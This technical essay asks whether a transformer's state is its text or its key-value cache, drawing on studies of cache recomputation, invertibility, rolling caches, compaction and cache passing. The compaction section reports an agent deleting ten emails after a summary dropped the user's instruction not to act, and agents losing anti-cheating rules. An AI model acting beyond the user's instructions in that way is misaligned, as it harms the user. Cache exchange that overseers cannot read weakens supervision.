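The post goes further, suggesting that the many routes interfere with one another like waves, and that transformers probably experience memory and thought as continuous in time, much as people do. The comparison to waves has some basis, since contributions that are added together can reinforce or cancel each other, but that is true of any sum. The diagram and the formula provide no evidence about whether a transformer experiences anything.

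### Comparison with recurrent networks

Recurrent neural networks are the standard example of a network with a state. In symbols, with h for the hidden state and x for the current token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The vector h stays the same size however long the text is, so the network has to overwrite parts of it to make room. Oren and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers, which replaced these recurrent networks, differ from them less than it seems. Researchers had usually presented transformers as a different kind of model because they have direct access to every earlier token. Oren and colleagues let the hidden state be a table with g(t) rows at step t. If g(t) is always 1, the result is an ordinary recurrent network. If g(t) = t, the table gains one row per token, and the equation describes a transformer if the rows hold keys and values. On this account, a transformer is different because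 its state grows and it never overwrites a row.

A third option is to cap the table at k rows. Oren and colleagues did this to existing models without retraining them. Once the table was full, the program dropped the row that had received the least attention in the current step. On whole books cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens, models from three families, each with about seven billion weights, predicted the text almost as well with 512 rows as with all 4,096. Other tasks needed more rows, and answering questions about details in scientific papers took about half of the full table. When GPT-4 compared stories, it chose the full-table version over the 256-row version in 47% of cases, but over the 1,024-row version in only 6%.

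These are small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much of its cache a current model needs. Dropping rows is more relevant to the question of state, because the remaining rows can contain information from tokens whose own rows are gone, as also happens when a program drops the oldest cache entry. To rebuild the same cache, a program would need the whole text and would have to repeat every deletion at the right step. The text and the history of deletions together still determine the state in principle, but the cache is by far the more natural thing to call the state.

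A state that only grows has the drawback of keeping outdated information. Suppose a character in a story puts a key in a drawer and someone later moves it to a shelf. A recurrent network can replace "drawer" with "shelf" in its hidden state. A transformer keeps its entries for the drawer unchanged and adds new ones for the shelf, so later computations that use the key's location must distinguish the current entry from the old one. But the old entries also make it easy to look up where the key was at first.

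Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, think this is a serious weakness. They distinguish looking something up in the history from keeping a summary of the current situation and updating it as new information arrives. A transformer can do the second only to a limited extent, because information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. An updated summary has to be at a higher layer than the one it builds on, and the lower layers at later positions can't read it. The blog post *information flow in transformers* describes the same restriction in programming terms: a value the network has written is available to only some of the later operations.

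Mozer and colleagues give the example of a 2025 conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about a man who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model gave advice on footwear for a riverbank, but when the user asked about a cash machine, it replied that the bank very likely had one. Newer models rarely make this mistake. Mozer and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier study of the smaller Gemma 2 9B, which represented "bank" as a riverbank only in its deeper layers. The lower layers at later tokens could not use that interpretation, so they started again from the more common sense of the word.

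The disagreement is partly about what "state" means. In the systems-theory sense, the cache is a state even if the model uses it badly, because the definition only requires that the cache and the next token together determine what follows. Mozer and colleagues want a state to be a compact and current summary, and a cache need not contain one that every layer can read. A model can get around this by writing its conclusion down, since a written token enters at the first layer and is available to every layer from then on. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing, such as which kind of bank a man with a fishing pole is driving to.

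## Whether the stored activations can be rebuilt from the text

Suppose a server has deleted the cache for "Time flies fast" but kept the three tokens. To rebuild the cache, a program looks up each token's embedding and computes the first layer's keys and values. It then runs the rest of that layer to get the stream entering the second layer at each position, computes the second layer's keys and values from that stream, and continues through the last layer. Because of the causal mask, the result matches the cache the server had built one token at a time.

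Many AI agents process the same popular documents, and each computes the same KV cache. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that publishers compute it once and charge for its use. On an Apple laptop chip, Qwen3-4B took 14.7 seconds to process a 3,774-token document, but only 0.3 seconds for one further step with the cache already in memory. Zhang accepts that the cache contains no information that isn't in the document, so buyers would be paying only to skip the computation.

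Rebuilding the stored activations from the text requires the same weights and the same numerical precision. When Zhang stored a cache with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, only 16 of the next 32 tokens matched. The tokens must also be in the same positions, since the keys depend on them.

The text also has to be complete. If a program processes two documents separately and joins the caches, the entries for the second document lack everything the model would have taken from the first. Some methods repair joined caches by recomputing the entries for a fraction of the tokens, but they lose some accuracy. The text also has to be saved as tokens, because the same letters can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "undo" as "un" and "do" where the tokenizer would use a single token, so tokenizing the saved letters again would produce a different cache.

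The last condition is the same arithmetic, which is harder to meet than it sounds.

### Six models with and without a cache

Qasim and colleagues tested the argument on six models, from one with 135 million weights up to Gemma 3 4B. Each model generated 30 tokens to answer why the sky is blue, always taking the most probable token. It did this once with a cache and once by reprocessing the whole text for every token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

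This test used one prompt and only 30 tokens, which may be too few to show rounding differences. In Thinking Machines' experiment with the Feynman prompt, all the replies agreed for 102 tokens before rounding separated them. The test is better evidence that the cache holds nothing important that the text doesn't determine. If it did, at least one of the six models would probably have diverged within 30 tokens.

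In a separate test, Qasim and colleagues rebuilt keys and values that matched the cached ones bit for bit. They started from the recorded residual stream entering each layer, not from the text, and applied that layer's weights to it a second time. The same operations on the same numbers should give the same result, so the match mostly confirms that keys and values are computed according to the equations.

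When Qasim and colleagues rebuilt Gemma's keys and values layer by layer, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a description continues, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The same model had matched all 30 tokens in their other test. They attribute the drop to Gemma's local layers, because their simple program didn't reproduce how those layers handle positions and limit attention to a window. If they are right, the program didn't meet one of the argument's conditions, so the drop isn't a counterexample.

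### Can one vector replace a token's cache entries?

Qasim and colleagues make the stronger claim that one residual stream vector per token is enough for all the layers. Their memory-saving method, KV-Direct, replaces old cache entries with these vectors and recomputes the keys and values when they are needed for attention. For Gemma 3 4B, this would cut storage from 136 KB per token to 5 KB (with 1 KB as 1,024 bytes).

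But a vector from one layer yields only that layer's keys and values. The stream entering layer 10, for example, lacks what layer 10 adds, so multiplying it by layer 11's matrices gives the wrong keys and values. To get the missing part, the program has to run layer 10 again, which also requires the layer-10 vectors of the earlier positions, and then do the same for every layer above. The vector isn't directly useful for the layers below 10, since the program can't simply run a layer backwards.

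To compute the keys and values of every layer, a program has to start from the vector that enters the first layer, which is the token's embedding. The program can look up the embedding from the token's number, and storing the embedding's 5,120 bytes instead of that 18-bit number gains nothing, because the program still has to run the whole model again.

The pseudocode for KV-Direct doesn't match the one-vector claim either. It stores a vector at each layer and recomputes that layer's keys and values from it. This works, but the storage grows with the number of layers. The cache and single-vector sizes in the table come from Qasim and colleagues, and the last column is the single-vector size multiplied by the number of layers.

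| Model | Layers | KV cache per token | One residual vector | One residual vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 30 | 22.5 KB | 1.1 KB | 33.8 KB |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 12 KB | 1.8 KB | 42 KB |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 112 KB | 2 KB | 56 KB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28 | 28 KB | 3 KB | 84 KB |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 28 KB | 3 KB | 84 KB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 136 KB | 5 KB | 170 KB |

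In five of the six models, the vectors would take up more memory than the cache they are meant to replace. Qwen3 0.6B is the exception because its keys and values are unusually large for the width of its residual stream.

An earlier method, *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), also stores the input to each layer and rebuilds keys and values from it. In Llama 2 7B this halves the memory, since one vector replaces a key and a value of the same width. In Llama 3.1 8B the input has 4,096 numbers, while the key and the value have 1,024 each, so storing the input would double the memory. For models whose keys and values are narrower in this way, *XQuant* stores a compressed version of the input instead.

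The one-vector idea does have some basis. Tomar and colleagues found that the inputs to successive layers are very similar, because each layer changes the stream only a little. A second version of their method stores the first layer's input and coarsely rounded differences between successive layers' inputs. It used a tenth of the memory of a normal cache and raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B by only 0.01. One vector therefore contains much of the information needed to describe the others, but the program still needs the differences, and the result is approximate.

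Qasim and colleagues report measurements in favour of KV-Direct. Over 20 turns of conversation, memory stayed at 42 MB while the normal cache grew to 103 MB. But they write that the prototype recomputed everything, and a program that does that can discard the residual vectors and keep the text. They also found that recomputing the keys and values of 500 tokens took less than a third of the time needed to read them from memory. That test started from stored vectors, so it leaves out the time needed to run the layers in between.

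### Replacing every vector at one layer

Qasim and colleagues also used activation patching to argue that the residual stream is the model's complete state. They ran a small model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the residual vectors at one layer of the question about France with those from the question about Australia. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australia run. The same happened at all 30 layers of this model and all 24 layers of another.

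This result was guaranteed, because the layers above the swap receive only the stream from below, and the stream at every position is now the one from the Australian run. Those layers apply the same weights to the same numbers, so any other answer would have meant a bug in the program. Researchers learn more from patching when they replace only some of the vectors, because the outcome then depends on what those vectors contain.

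The vectors at any one layer also aren't a complete state, because they determine only the next token and not a longer answer. Suppose the program swaps the vectors at layer 10 and then adds another token using its cache. The new token is processed from layer 1, and in the first nine layers it attends to cached keys and values from the question about France. The program would have to replace those too, and it can't compute them by running the model upward from layer 10. It would first have to work out which text the layer-10 vectors came from.

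### Recovering the text from the activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that two different texts give different vectors at the last position.

The theorem is about inputs made of real tokens, and there are only finitely many of those up to a given length, so it can hold even though single steps inside a transformer lose information. The rescaling before each step, for example, turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into practically the same vector. For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that transformers aren't invertible in the strict sense, where the input can be any vectors.

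A toy model with a single weight w shows the idea of the proof. Suppose it turns text A into the number w² and text B into 3w − 2. The two texts collide only if

w² = 3w − 2, or (w − 1)(w − 2) = 0

so w must be exactly 1 or exactly 2. If w is a random draw from a continuous range, the probability of hitting either number is zero.

In a real model, the distance between the vectors of two texts is a function of billions of weights. Because the model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that pass the last embedding through unchanged. Otherwise, they set an attention head to attend to the first token that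 differs. Random initial weights therefore give the texts different vectors with probability one. This remains true after training, because a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't compress a region that has volume into the zero-volume set where the vectors are equal.

The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes finitely many steps of limited size, and that all the functions in the network are real-analytic. An engineer could still force a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

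The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, which matters more here. With 16-bit numbers, the top vector of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits, so it can take at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ values. With 2¹⁸ tokens to choose from, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁸ texts of 2,276 tokens, so some of them must share a vector. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a collision may never occur in practice, but the theorem can't be strictly true of the model as it runs on a computer.

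Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last vectors of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, about five billion pairs in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The researchers then took the ten texts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to four bits didn't cause any either.

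Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered texts with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the vectors at every position of one layer. For the first position, it runs the model on one token after another until the resulting vector matches the stored one. It keeps that token and moves on to the second position. In a test on 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per text. It was that fast mostly because it tried promising tokens first; trying them in random order took over an hour. By the theorem, the last vector alone should be enough to recover the text, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

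They conclude that a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text, and that the same privacy rules should apply. This seems right, given how well the recovery worked. They also conclude that the last vector faithfully encodes the whole input, but this means only that the vectors of two different texts differ somewhere. The layers above may not respond to the difference, so the model doesn't necessarily "know" everything one could extract from the vector.

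The main consequence for the question of state is that, for someone who has the weights, the text and the activations are each redundant given the other. Qasim and colleagues call the cache redundant because a program can compute it from something else, and Levy and colleagues say that it adds nothing to the tokens. Because the same argument applies to the text, neither side can rule out the other's candidate for the state by pointing out that it contains no extra information.

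### Rounding and batching

All of this leaves out rounding, which makes results depend on the order of additions, though that order isn't random. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. But when one row was multiplied alone instead of together with 2,047 others, the numbers for that row changed, because the software uses different procedures for different matrix sizes.

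Rebuilding a cache changes the sizes too, because the program processes many positions together instead of one at a time. In Zhang's own test, a run with a loaded cache and a run from scratch produced the same 24 tokens, but their scores for the next token differed by up to 0.02. The difference is usually harmless, but it doesn't fit Zhang's description of the loaded cache as bit-for-bit the same as a new one.

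Differences this small rarely change a token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them while the model was serving several at once. The two replies to each request, each 512 tokens long, typically began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some pairs matched completely. After the first difference almost nothing matched, because the model was continuing a different text.

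In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report a much larger effect. They compared 31,500 pairs of runs, with and without a cache, and every pair diverged. Rounding seems unlikely to explain this. In one of their models, the vectors from the two runs were almost unrelated after a single layer, which suggests a problem with the comparison. In a smaller, more plausible test from the same paper, the two methods chose different tokens about 1% of the time with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers.

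Engineers can also make recomputation exact. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on reproducible inference, requires that results stay the same even if a server shares, deletes or recomputes parts of a cache. Gond and colleagues built a system that lets the model generate at full speed, then replays the new tokens in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back and continues from the last one that did. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

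The best demonstration that exact agreement is possible comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. One program generates the answers, and another computes each token's probability from the finished text. The two programs' probabilities normally differ slightly. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of additions in both, the difference was zero throughout training, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, which is a far more demanding check than 30 matching tokens.

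Approximate agreement is enough for some purposes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check whether a company ran the model it claims to have run. The checker runs the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass to get the scores and activations at every position, then compares them with the company's, allowing for rounding differences.

Rounding therefore weakens the recomputation argument only slightly. Recomputing the activations from the text gives values close enough for almost any purpose, and identical values if the operations run in the same order. Levy and colleagues' phrase "exactly the same" is true only if the software controls that order.

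### What the next step reads

The runs of the Feynman test had identical text up to the point where they diverged. Only the last digits of the activations differed, and the choice of the next token depended on those differences. This dependence is normally not visible, because the same text gives nearly the same activations and the same next token.

The text can thus determine the activations, but the next step takes only the latest token directly from it. The step takes the rest of its information from the keys and values, whether a program saved them earlier or has just recomputed them.

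## What happens when the activations are kept and the text is dropped

If a program keeps the whole text, it can recompute the cache, so it makes little practical difference whether the text or the cache is called the state. The difference starts to matter when a program discards the oldest tokens but keeps the cache entries for the later ones, because those entries can still contain information from the discarded tokens.

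Suppose one text begins "The secret code is: ER" and another "The oldest train was: ER", and both continue with the same long description of trees and roads. If a program drops the text and cache entries before "ER", the remaining texts are identical. But the remaining cache entries differ, because two different texts almost surely give different vectors, by a theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. The remaining text therefore doesn't determine the remaining cache, and the text can be called the state only if it includes the words the program dropped.

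Experiments can test whether a model can use that difference. They compare how well the model does when a program keeps the old entries with how well it does when the program deletes them and processes the remaining text afresh. If the old entries held nothing useful beyond the remaining text, the model should do equally well both ways.

### A secret code that leaves the window

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) ran this comparison on five open models: Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Each prompt starts with a one-token secret code, continues with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ends with a request for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four candidate answers not listed in the prompt, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

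There were three conditions:

- Rolling cache: the program processes the prompt token by token and keeps the entries for the latest 512 positions. After each new token it deletes the oldest entry, but it never recomputes the others.
- Last window: the program processes only the last 512 tokens, from scratch.
- Full prompt: the model processes everything with its normal attention.

DeLise and Cromelin varied the amount of filler to move the code across the boundary of the last 512 tokens. When the code was one step past the boundary, all five models scored 100% with the rolling cache but averaged 24.4% with the last window recomputed.

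DeLise and Cromelin point out that this result is less impressive than it looks. The program deletes the oldest entry only after processing the new token. When it processes the last token of the prompt, the cache still holds entries for the 512 positions before it, the oldest of which is the code. The last position can therefore read the code directly, while the recomputed window doesn't contain it.

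Two steps past the boundary, the code's entry has left the cache by the time the last token arrives, and accuracy varies widely between models. In a second experiment, a longer phrase introduced the code ("The secret code is defined by the following identifier:"). The table gives the rolling-cache accuracy from 100 trials each.

| Model | Short phrase, 2 steps past | Long phrase, 2 steps past | Long phrase, 10 steps past |
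|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

These distances still leave the models a shortcut. The closing question ("Question: What is the secret code? Answer:") is about ten tokens long, and two steps past the boundary, only its last token comes too late to read the code. The model could look up the code at an earlier token of the question, and the last position could read the result from there. The information would then remain available after the entry it came from is out of reach, but only for a few positions.

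The third experiment rules out this shortcut. The prompt announces that the secret will be whatever follows a certain marker. After 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker and the code appear, followed by more filler. In the hard cases, the code was 32 to 256 positions past the boundary, so its entry had disappeared before the question began and only the entries for filler words could still hold it. When the announcement and the code were less than a window apart, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With gaps of 512 tokens or more, Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models scored close to chance.

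So at least one model can carry a code through the entries for words about trees and roads. It is less clear whether the announcement also survived the long gaps, because a marker followed by a code stands out from the filler, and a model might pass the code on without being told to.

DeLise and Cromelin note that Mistral and Glimmer both have attention windows in their published designs, and suggest that training with a window might teach a model to relay information. Comparing the five models can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways. For example, Glimmer is by far the largest.

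Informal experiments on Qwen2.5 models, posted on X in April 2026, gave more mixed results. A user dropped up to 20 tokens from the start of an 87-token prompt and compared the old cache entries with recomputed ones. After correcting the keys for position, the user found hardly any difference. But when a model generated text from the trimmed cache, it soon began repeating itself. These tests are weak evidence because the prompts were very short and the user found and fixed several bugs during the work. The repetition may also have little to do with lost information. Many models attend heavily to the first few tokens, and DeLise and Cromelin cite earlier findings that deleting those entries can make a model unstable.

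### How far retained activations can reach

Suppose every layer lets a position attend to W positions, counting itself. Each layer can then bring in information from at most W − 1 positions further back. Write Rₗ for the reach after l layers:

R₀ = 0

Rₗ₊₁ = Rₗ + (W − 1)

After all L layers, the reach is L(W − 1) positions. With two layers and a window of three, the second layer at position 10 reads what the first layer computed at positions 8, 9 and 10, and the first layer at position 8 read tokens 6, 7 and 8. Position 10 therefore reaches back to token 6, a reach of 2 × 2 = 4. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so with a window of 512 its reach is 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions.

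The reach of over 16,000 positions depends on retaining activations from older tokens, which the network must have processed either in one pass over the whole text or earlier in a rolling cache. A program that recomputes only the last 512 tokens has no activations from older ones, so its reach is 511 positions however many layers the model has.

DeLise and Cromelin compare the rolling cache to a recurrent network and suggest that retained activations could pass information forward repeatedly. However, each step forward also moves the information up a layer, so after 32 steps Llama has no layers left. As with the updated summaries that Mozer and colleagues discuss, the information can go further only if the model outputs it as text.

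Because of the same limit, the view that the text is the state is still partly right. The most recent 16,000 or so tokens determine everything in Llama's rolling cache. A program that had saved all of them could rebuild the cache by repeating the deletions, but it couldn't do so from only the 512 tokens still in the window.

In practice the reach is probably much shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that the effective reach stays proportional to W, however many layers there are. Each layer dilutes distant information by averaging it with other information, and because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, the distant share shrinks exponentially. DeLise and Cromelin's results fit this. The code in their prompts was at most 767 positions from the end, a small fraction of the theoretical reach, and most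 of the models had already lost it.

### Conclusions stored at later positions

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, offers an explanation of how a model can still use information from a token after that token's own cache entries are gone. In one test, the prompt stated that an order may be cancelled only if its status is "pending", then gave an order's status as "pending". After the model processed the prompt, Li replaced the keys and values for the order's status with those for "shipped" and left the later ones unchanged. This form of activation patching is called a cache transplant. The model still cancelled the order.

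When Li recomputed everything after the status as well, the decision changed as it should. Transplanting the eight most influential later positions produced 74 to 79% of the change, while transplanting eight random ones produced at most 3.5%. The influential positions were mostly punctuation marks and line breaks. Li estimates that the status itself accounts for less than 1% of the decision, although the figure for Mistral 7B was about 14%.

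To test whether the later positions held only a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule so that the correct decision flipped. Transplanting the later entries carried the new decision over almost completely, so those entries must have contained the decision itself. The model had worked it out while reading the prompt, before being asked for it.

When an 8B model wrote out a chain of thought first, however, replacing the status entries alone was enough to correct the decision, because the model went back to the status while reasoning.

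Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, found a similar effect with worked examples, which often improve a model's answers when they precede a question. Accuracy was 58.42% without examples and 63.39% with them. In a third condition, the model processed the examples and the question, and then the program deleted the cache entries for the examples, leaving only entries for the same text as in the condition without examples. Accuracy was 62.34%, so almost four fifths of the benefit remained in the question's own entries.

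### Passages processed separately and then joined

Conversely, the text can be complete while the activations lack context they should have had. For example, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents can save time by computing a cache for each passage in advance, then joining the caches of the passages a search returns.

Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and a later one gives a short biography. In a normal pass, positions in the biography can attend to the earlier passage, so the biography's entries can encode that this person directed the film. If the program processed the biography alone, its entries don't contain that connection, and the model has to make it while processing the question.

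Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow KV*, measured how much this lowers a model's scores and how much of the loss a program can recover with little computation. Their method recomputes only the 15% of tokens that the question attends to most, giving them access to all the earlier text. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3 14B.

| Test | Whole text in one pass | Separate caches, joined | Joined, 15% recomputed |
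|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 51.6 | 11.6 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue | 37.2 | 10.1 | 33.9 |
| HotpotQA | 59.2 | 30.6 | 59.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 16.5 | 20.8 | 22.9 |

The first three tests require the model to combine facts from different passages. The passages are the same in every column, so the fall from 51.6 to 11.6 can only come from the activations. Missing context may not explain the whole fall, because each passage's keys also encode positions counted from the start of that passage, which could cause errors once the passages are joined. Llama 3.1 8B's score on 2WikiMQA fell less, from 45.9 to 30.7, and recomputation brought it back to 42.1.

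The choice of which tokens to recompute matters a great deal. An older method that recomputes the same share of tokens, but at fixed places such as the start of each passage, reached only 37.0 on 2WikiMQA with Qwen. Apparently a small number of positions hold most of the connections between passages, much as Li found for the order status.

NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, is the exception. Both Qwen and Llama did better on it with joined caches than with a normal pass, so access to all the earlier text isn't always an advantage. For some passages, that access makes little difference. Li inserted the caches of self-contained instructions into new prompts, after adjusting the keys for position, and the next-token scores in twelve models were close to those from full recomputation.

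### Replacing a conversation with a summary

Long conversations eventually fill a model's context window. Many programs then prompt the model for a summary, delete everything else and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. The model then computes new activations from the summary, so it loses the text that the summary leaves out and whatever the old activations contained.

Dropped text can matter a lot. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first. Then a summary left out the instruction, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

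Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied such omissions in long programming tasks. The agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone.

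The problem mostly didn't show up in test scores. For the two models with the longest contexts that compacted regularly, summarising more often made little difference to the results, because an agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, although those files don't contain the rules.

These are all losses of text, which a program could avoid by keeping the text, so they don't show whether the activations also matter. Testing that requires keeping the summary's words the same and changing only its cache entries. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMENTO* with models they had trained to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still read the block.

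For the comparison, the program also discarded the summary's entries and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model had been trained only with the original entries, not recomputed ones.

Kontonis and colleagues also looked directly for traces of the deleted text. They inserted a random five-digit number into a block of reasoning and trained a small network to read the digits from the keys and values of the summary that followed. The summary didn't mention the number, but the network got about 65% of the digits right for Qwen3 8B and 71% for Qwen3 32B, where guessing would give 10%. The network got 27% and 23% right from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was deleted. It did no better than chance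 on a summary written before the number appeared. These results show that traces of the deleted text remain, but not that the model uses the number, which it had no reason to need.

Another way to save space is to shrink the cache itself. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) describes a method that replaces a long cache with a much smaller set of keys and values chosen to imitate its effect on attention. In the paper's comparison, summaries quickly made models worse at tasks that draw on details from across a long text. The method also works on top of a summary. In one test, summarizing text that averaged 6,340 tokens and then compacting the summary left the equivalent of 31 cache entries, and the model did about as well as with the ordinary summary, which was ten times as long.

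### Passing caches between models

Models that work together normally exchange written messages. A program can instead pass one model's cache to another, which saves the time needed to write a message and might convey things the message would leave out. The receiver can use the cache unchanged if the two are copies of the same model; otherwise the cache needs some form of translation.

Fu and colleagues trained a network that passes one model's cache of keys and values to another model. Both models process the same question, and the network combines the sender's cache with the receiver's, layer by layer, without changing either model's weights. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, a small receiver, Qwen3 0.6B, averaged 37.0% alone, 42.6% with a written analysis from Qwen2.5 0.5B, and 48.0% with that model's cache. On one of the sets, passing the cache took 0.40 seconds per question,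 compared with 1.52 seconds for passing text.

Most of the gain over written messages seems to come from the translating network, which had 478 million weights of its own and was trained on 500,000 examples. Fu and colleagues also trained a version in which the sender was another copy of the receiver, so it had no knowledge that the receiver lacked. This version still averaged 46.4%, well above the written messages. Using a different model's cache added perhaps 1.5 percentage points.

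The receiver also needed its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translation of the sender's cache instead of combining the two, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. By contrast, any model can read a written message.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on exchanging embeddings, activations or caches between models, twelve of which assume that the sender and receiver are the same model. Even when they are the same, passing a cache saves time only if moving it takes less time than writing and reading the message would. People can't read a cache, and Liu cites evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with the cache. Where people need to supervise the exchange, Liu suggests sending a short written message along with the cache and checking that the two agree.

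## How much sequential computation fits between written tokens

The upward-only flow that Mozer and colleagues criticise also limits how far a model can build on its cached results. If layer 12 resolves "he" to the chef, later positions can use that result only from layer 13 up, and a step that depends on layer 13's result can run no earlier than layer 14. Each dependent step needs at least one further layer, even if the steps are spread over many positions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call cached results "depth-frozen" for this reason.

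### Sixty layers and a hundred positions

A 60-layer network that reads a 100-token prompt performs 60 × 100 = 6,000 layer computations. The 100 computations at any one layer don't depend on each other, so the longest chain in which each step depends on the previous one has 60 steps.

If the model writes the 100 tokens itself, the token produced at the top of each column enters at the bottom of the next. A chain of computation can then go up 60 layers, through the token, up another 60, and so on, for up to 6,000 steps.

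The longer chain has 99 bottlenecks, because only the chosen token carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom. In Gemma 3 4B, each token carries at most 18 bits. If a 60-layer model reaches a conclusion in layer 50 and the token doesn't express it, later positions can either read the conclusion in the last ten layers or work it out again.

*Information flow in transformers* describes a trade-off between how much computation goes into a result and how many layers remain to use it. A result from four fifths of the way up the network reflects much more computation than one from a fifth of the way up, but later positions can use it only in the last fifth of the layers.

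The restriction exists so that training can run in parallel. The whole text is available during training, so the network can process all positions together, one layer at a time. If the first layer at one position could read the top layer at the previous position, it would have to wait for all the layers there to finish. During generation it has to wait anyway, since the next token doesn't exist yet. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction therefore gains nothing during generation.

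A model with sixty layers can sometimes do more between tokens than a person could do in sixty steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups 64 times. A person following the ball takes 64 steps. A network given a description of all the shuffles could combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once, then combine the results in pairs again. After six rounds it has a single rearrangement that covers all 64 shuffles. The number of layers is a limit only when a task doesn't allow this kind of regrouping, or when the model hasn't learned to do it.

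### What theorists have proved

Six rounds are enough for 64 shuffles, but a million shuffles take 20, and a long enough game needs more rounds than the model has layers. Theorists study the case where the input grows without limit while the number of layers stays fixed.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier proofs about transformers that write no intermediate steps. If the numbers inside such a network have limited precision and its vectors don't grow too fast with the length of the input, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of reasonable size can solve these problems with a fixed number of levels, using gates that can check, for example, whether most of their inputs are on. Li and colleagues showed that if each number also has a fixed number of bits, the network can't solve every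 problem in TC⁰.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on sequential computation. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The model writes the value of one gate per token. Each gate depends only on the values of earlier gates, which attention can look up.

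Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They allow the precision to grow slowly with the input and slightly modify the normalisation.

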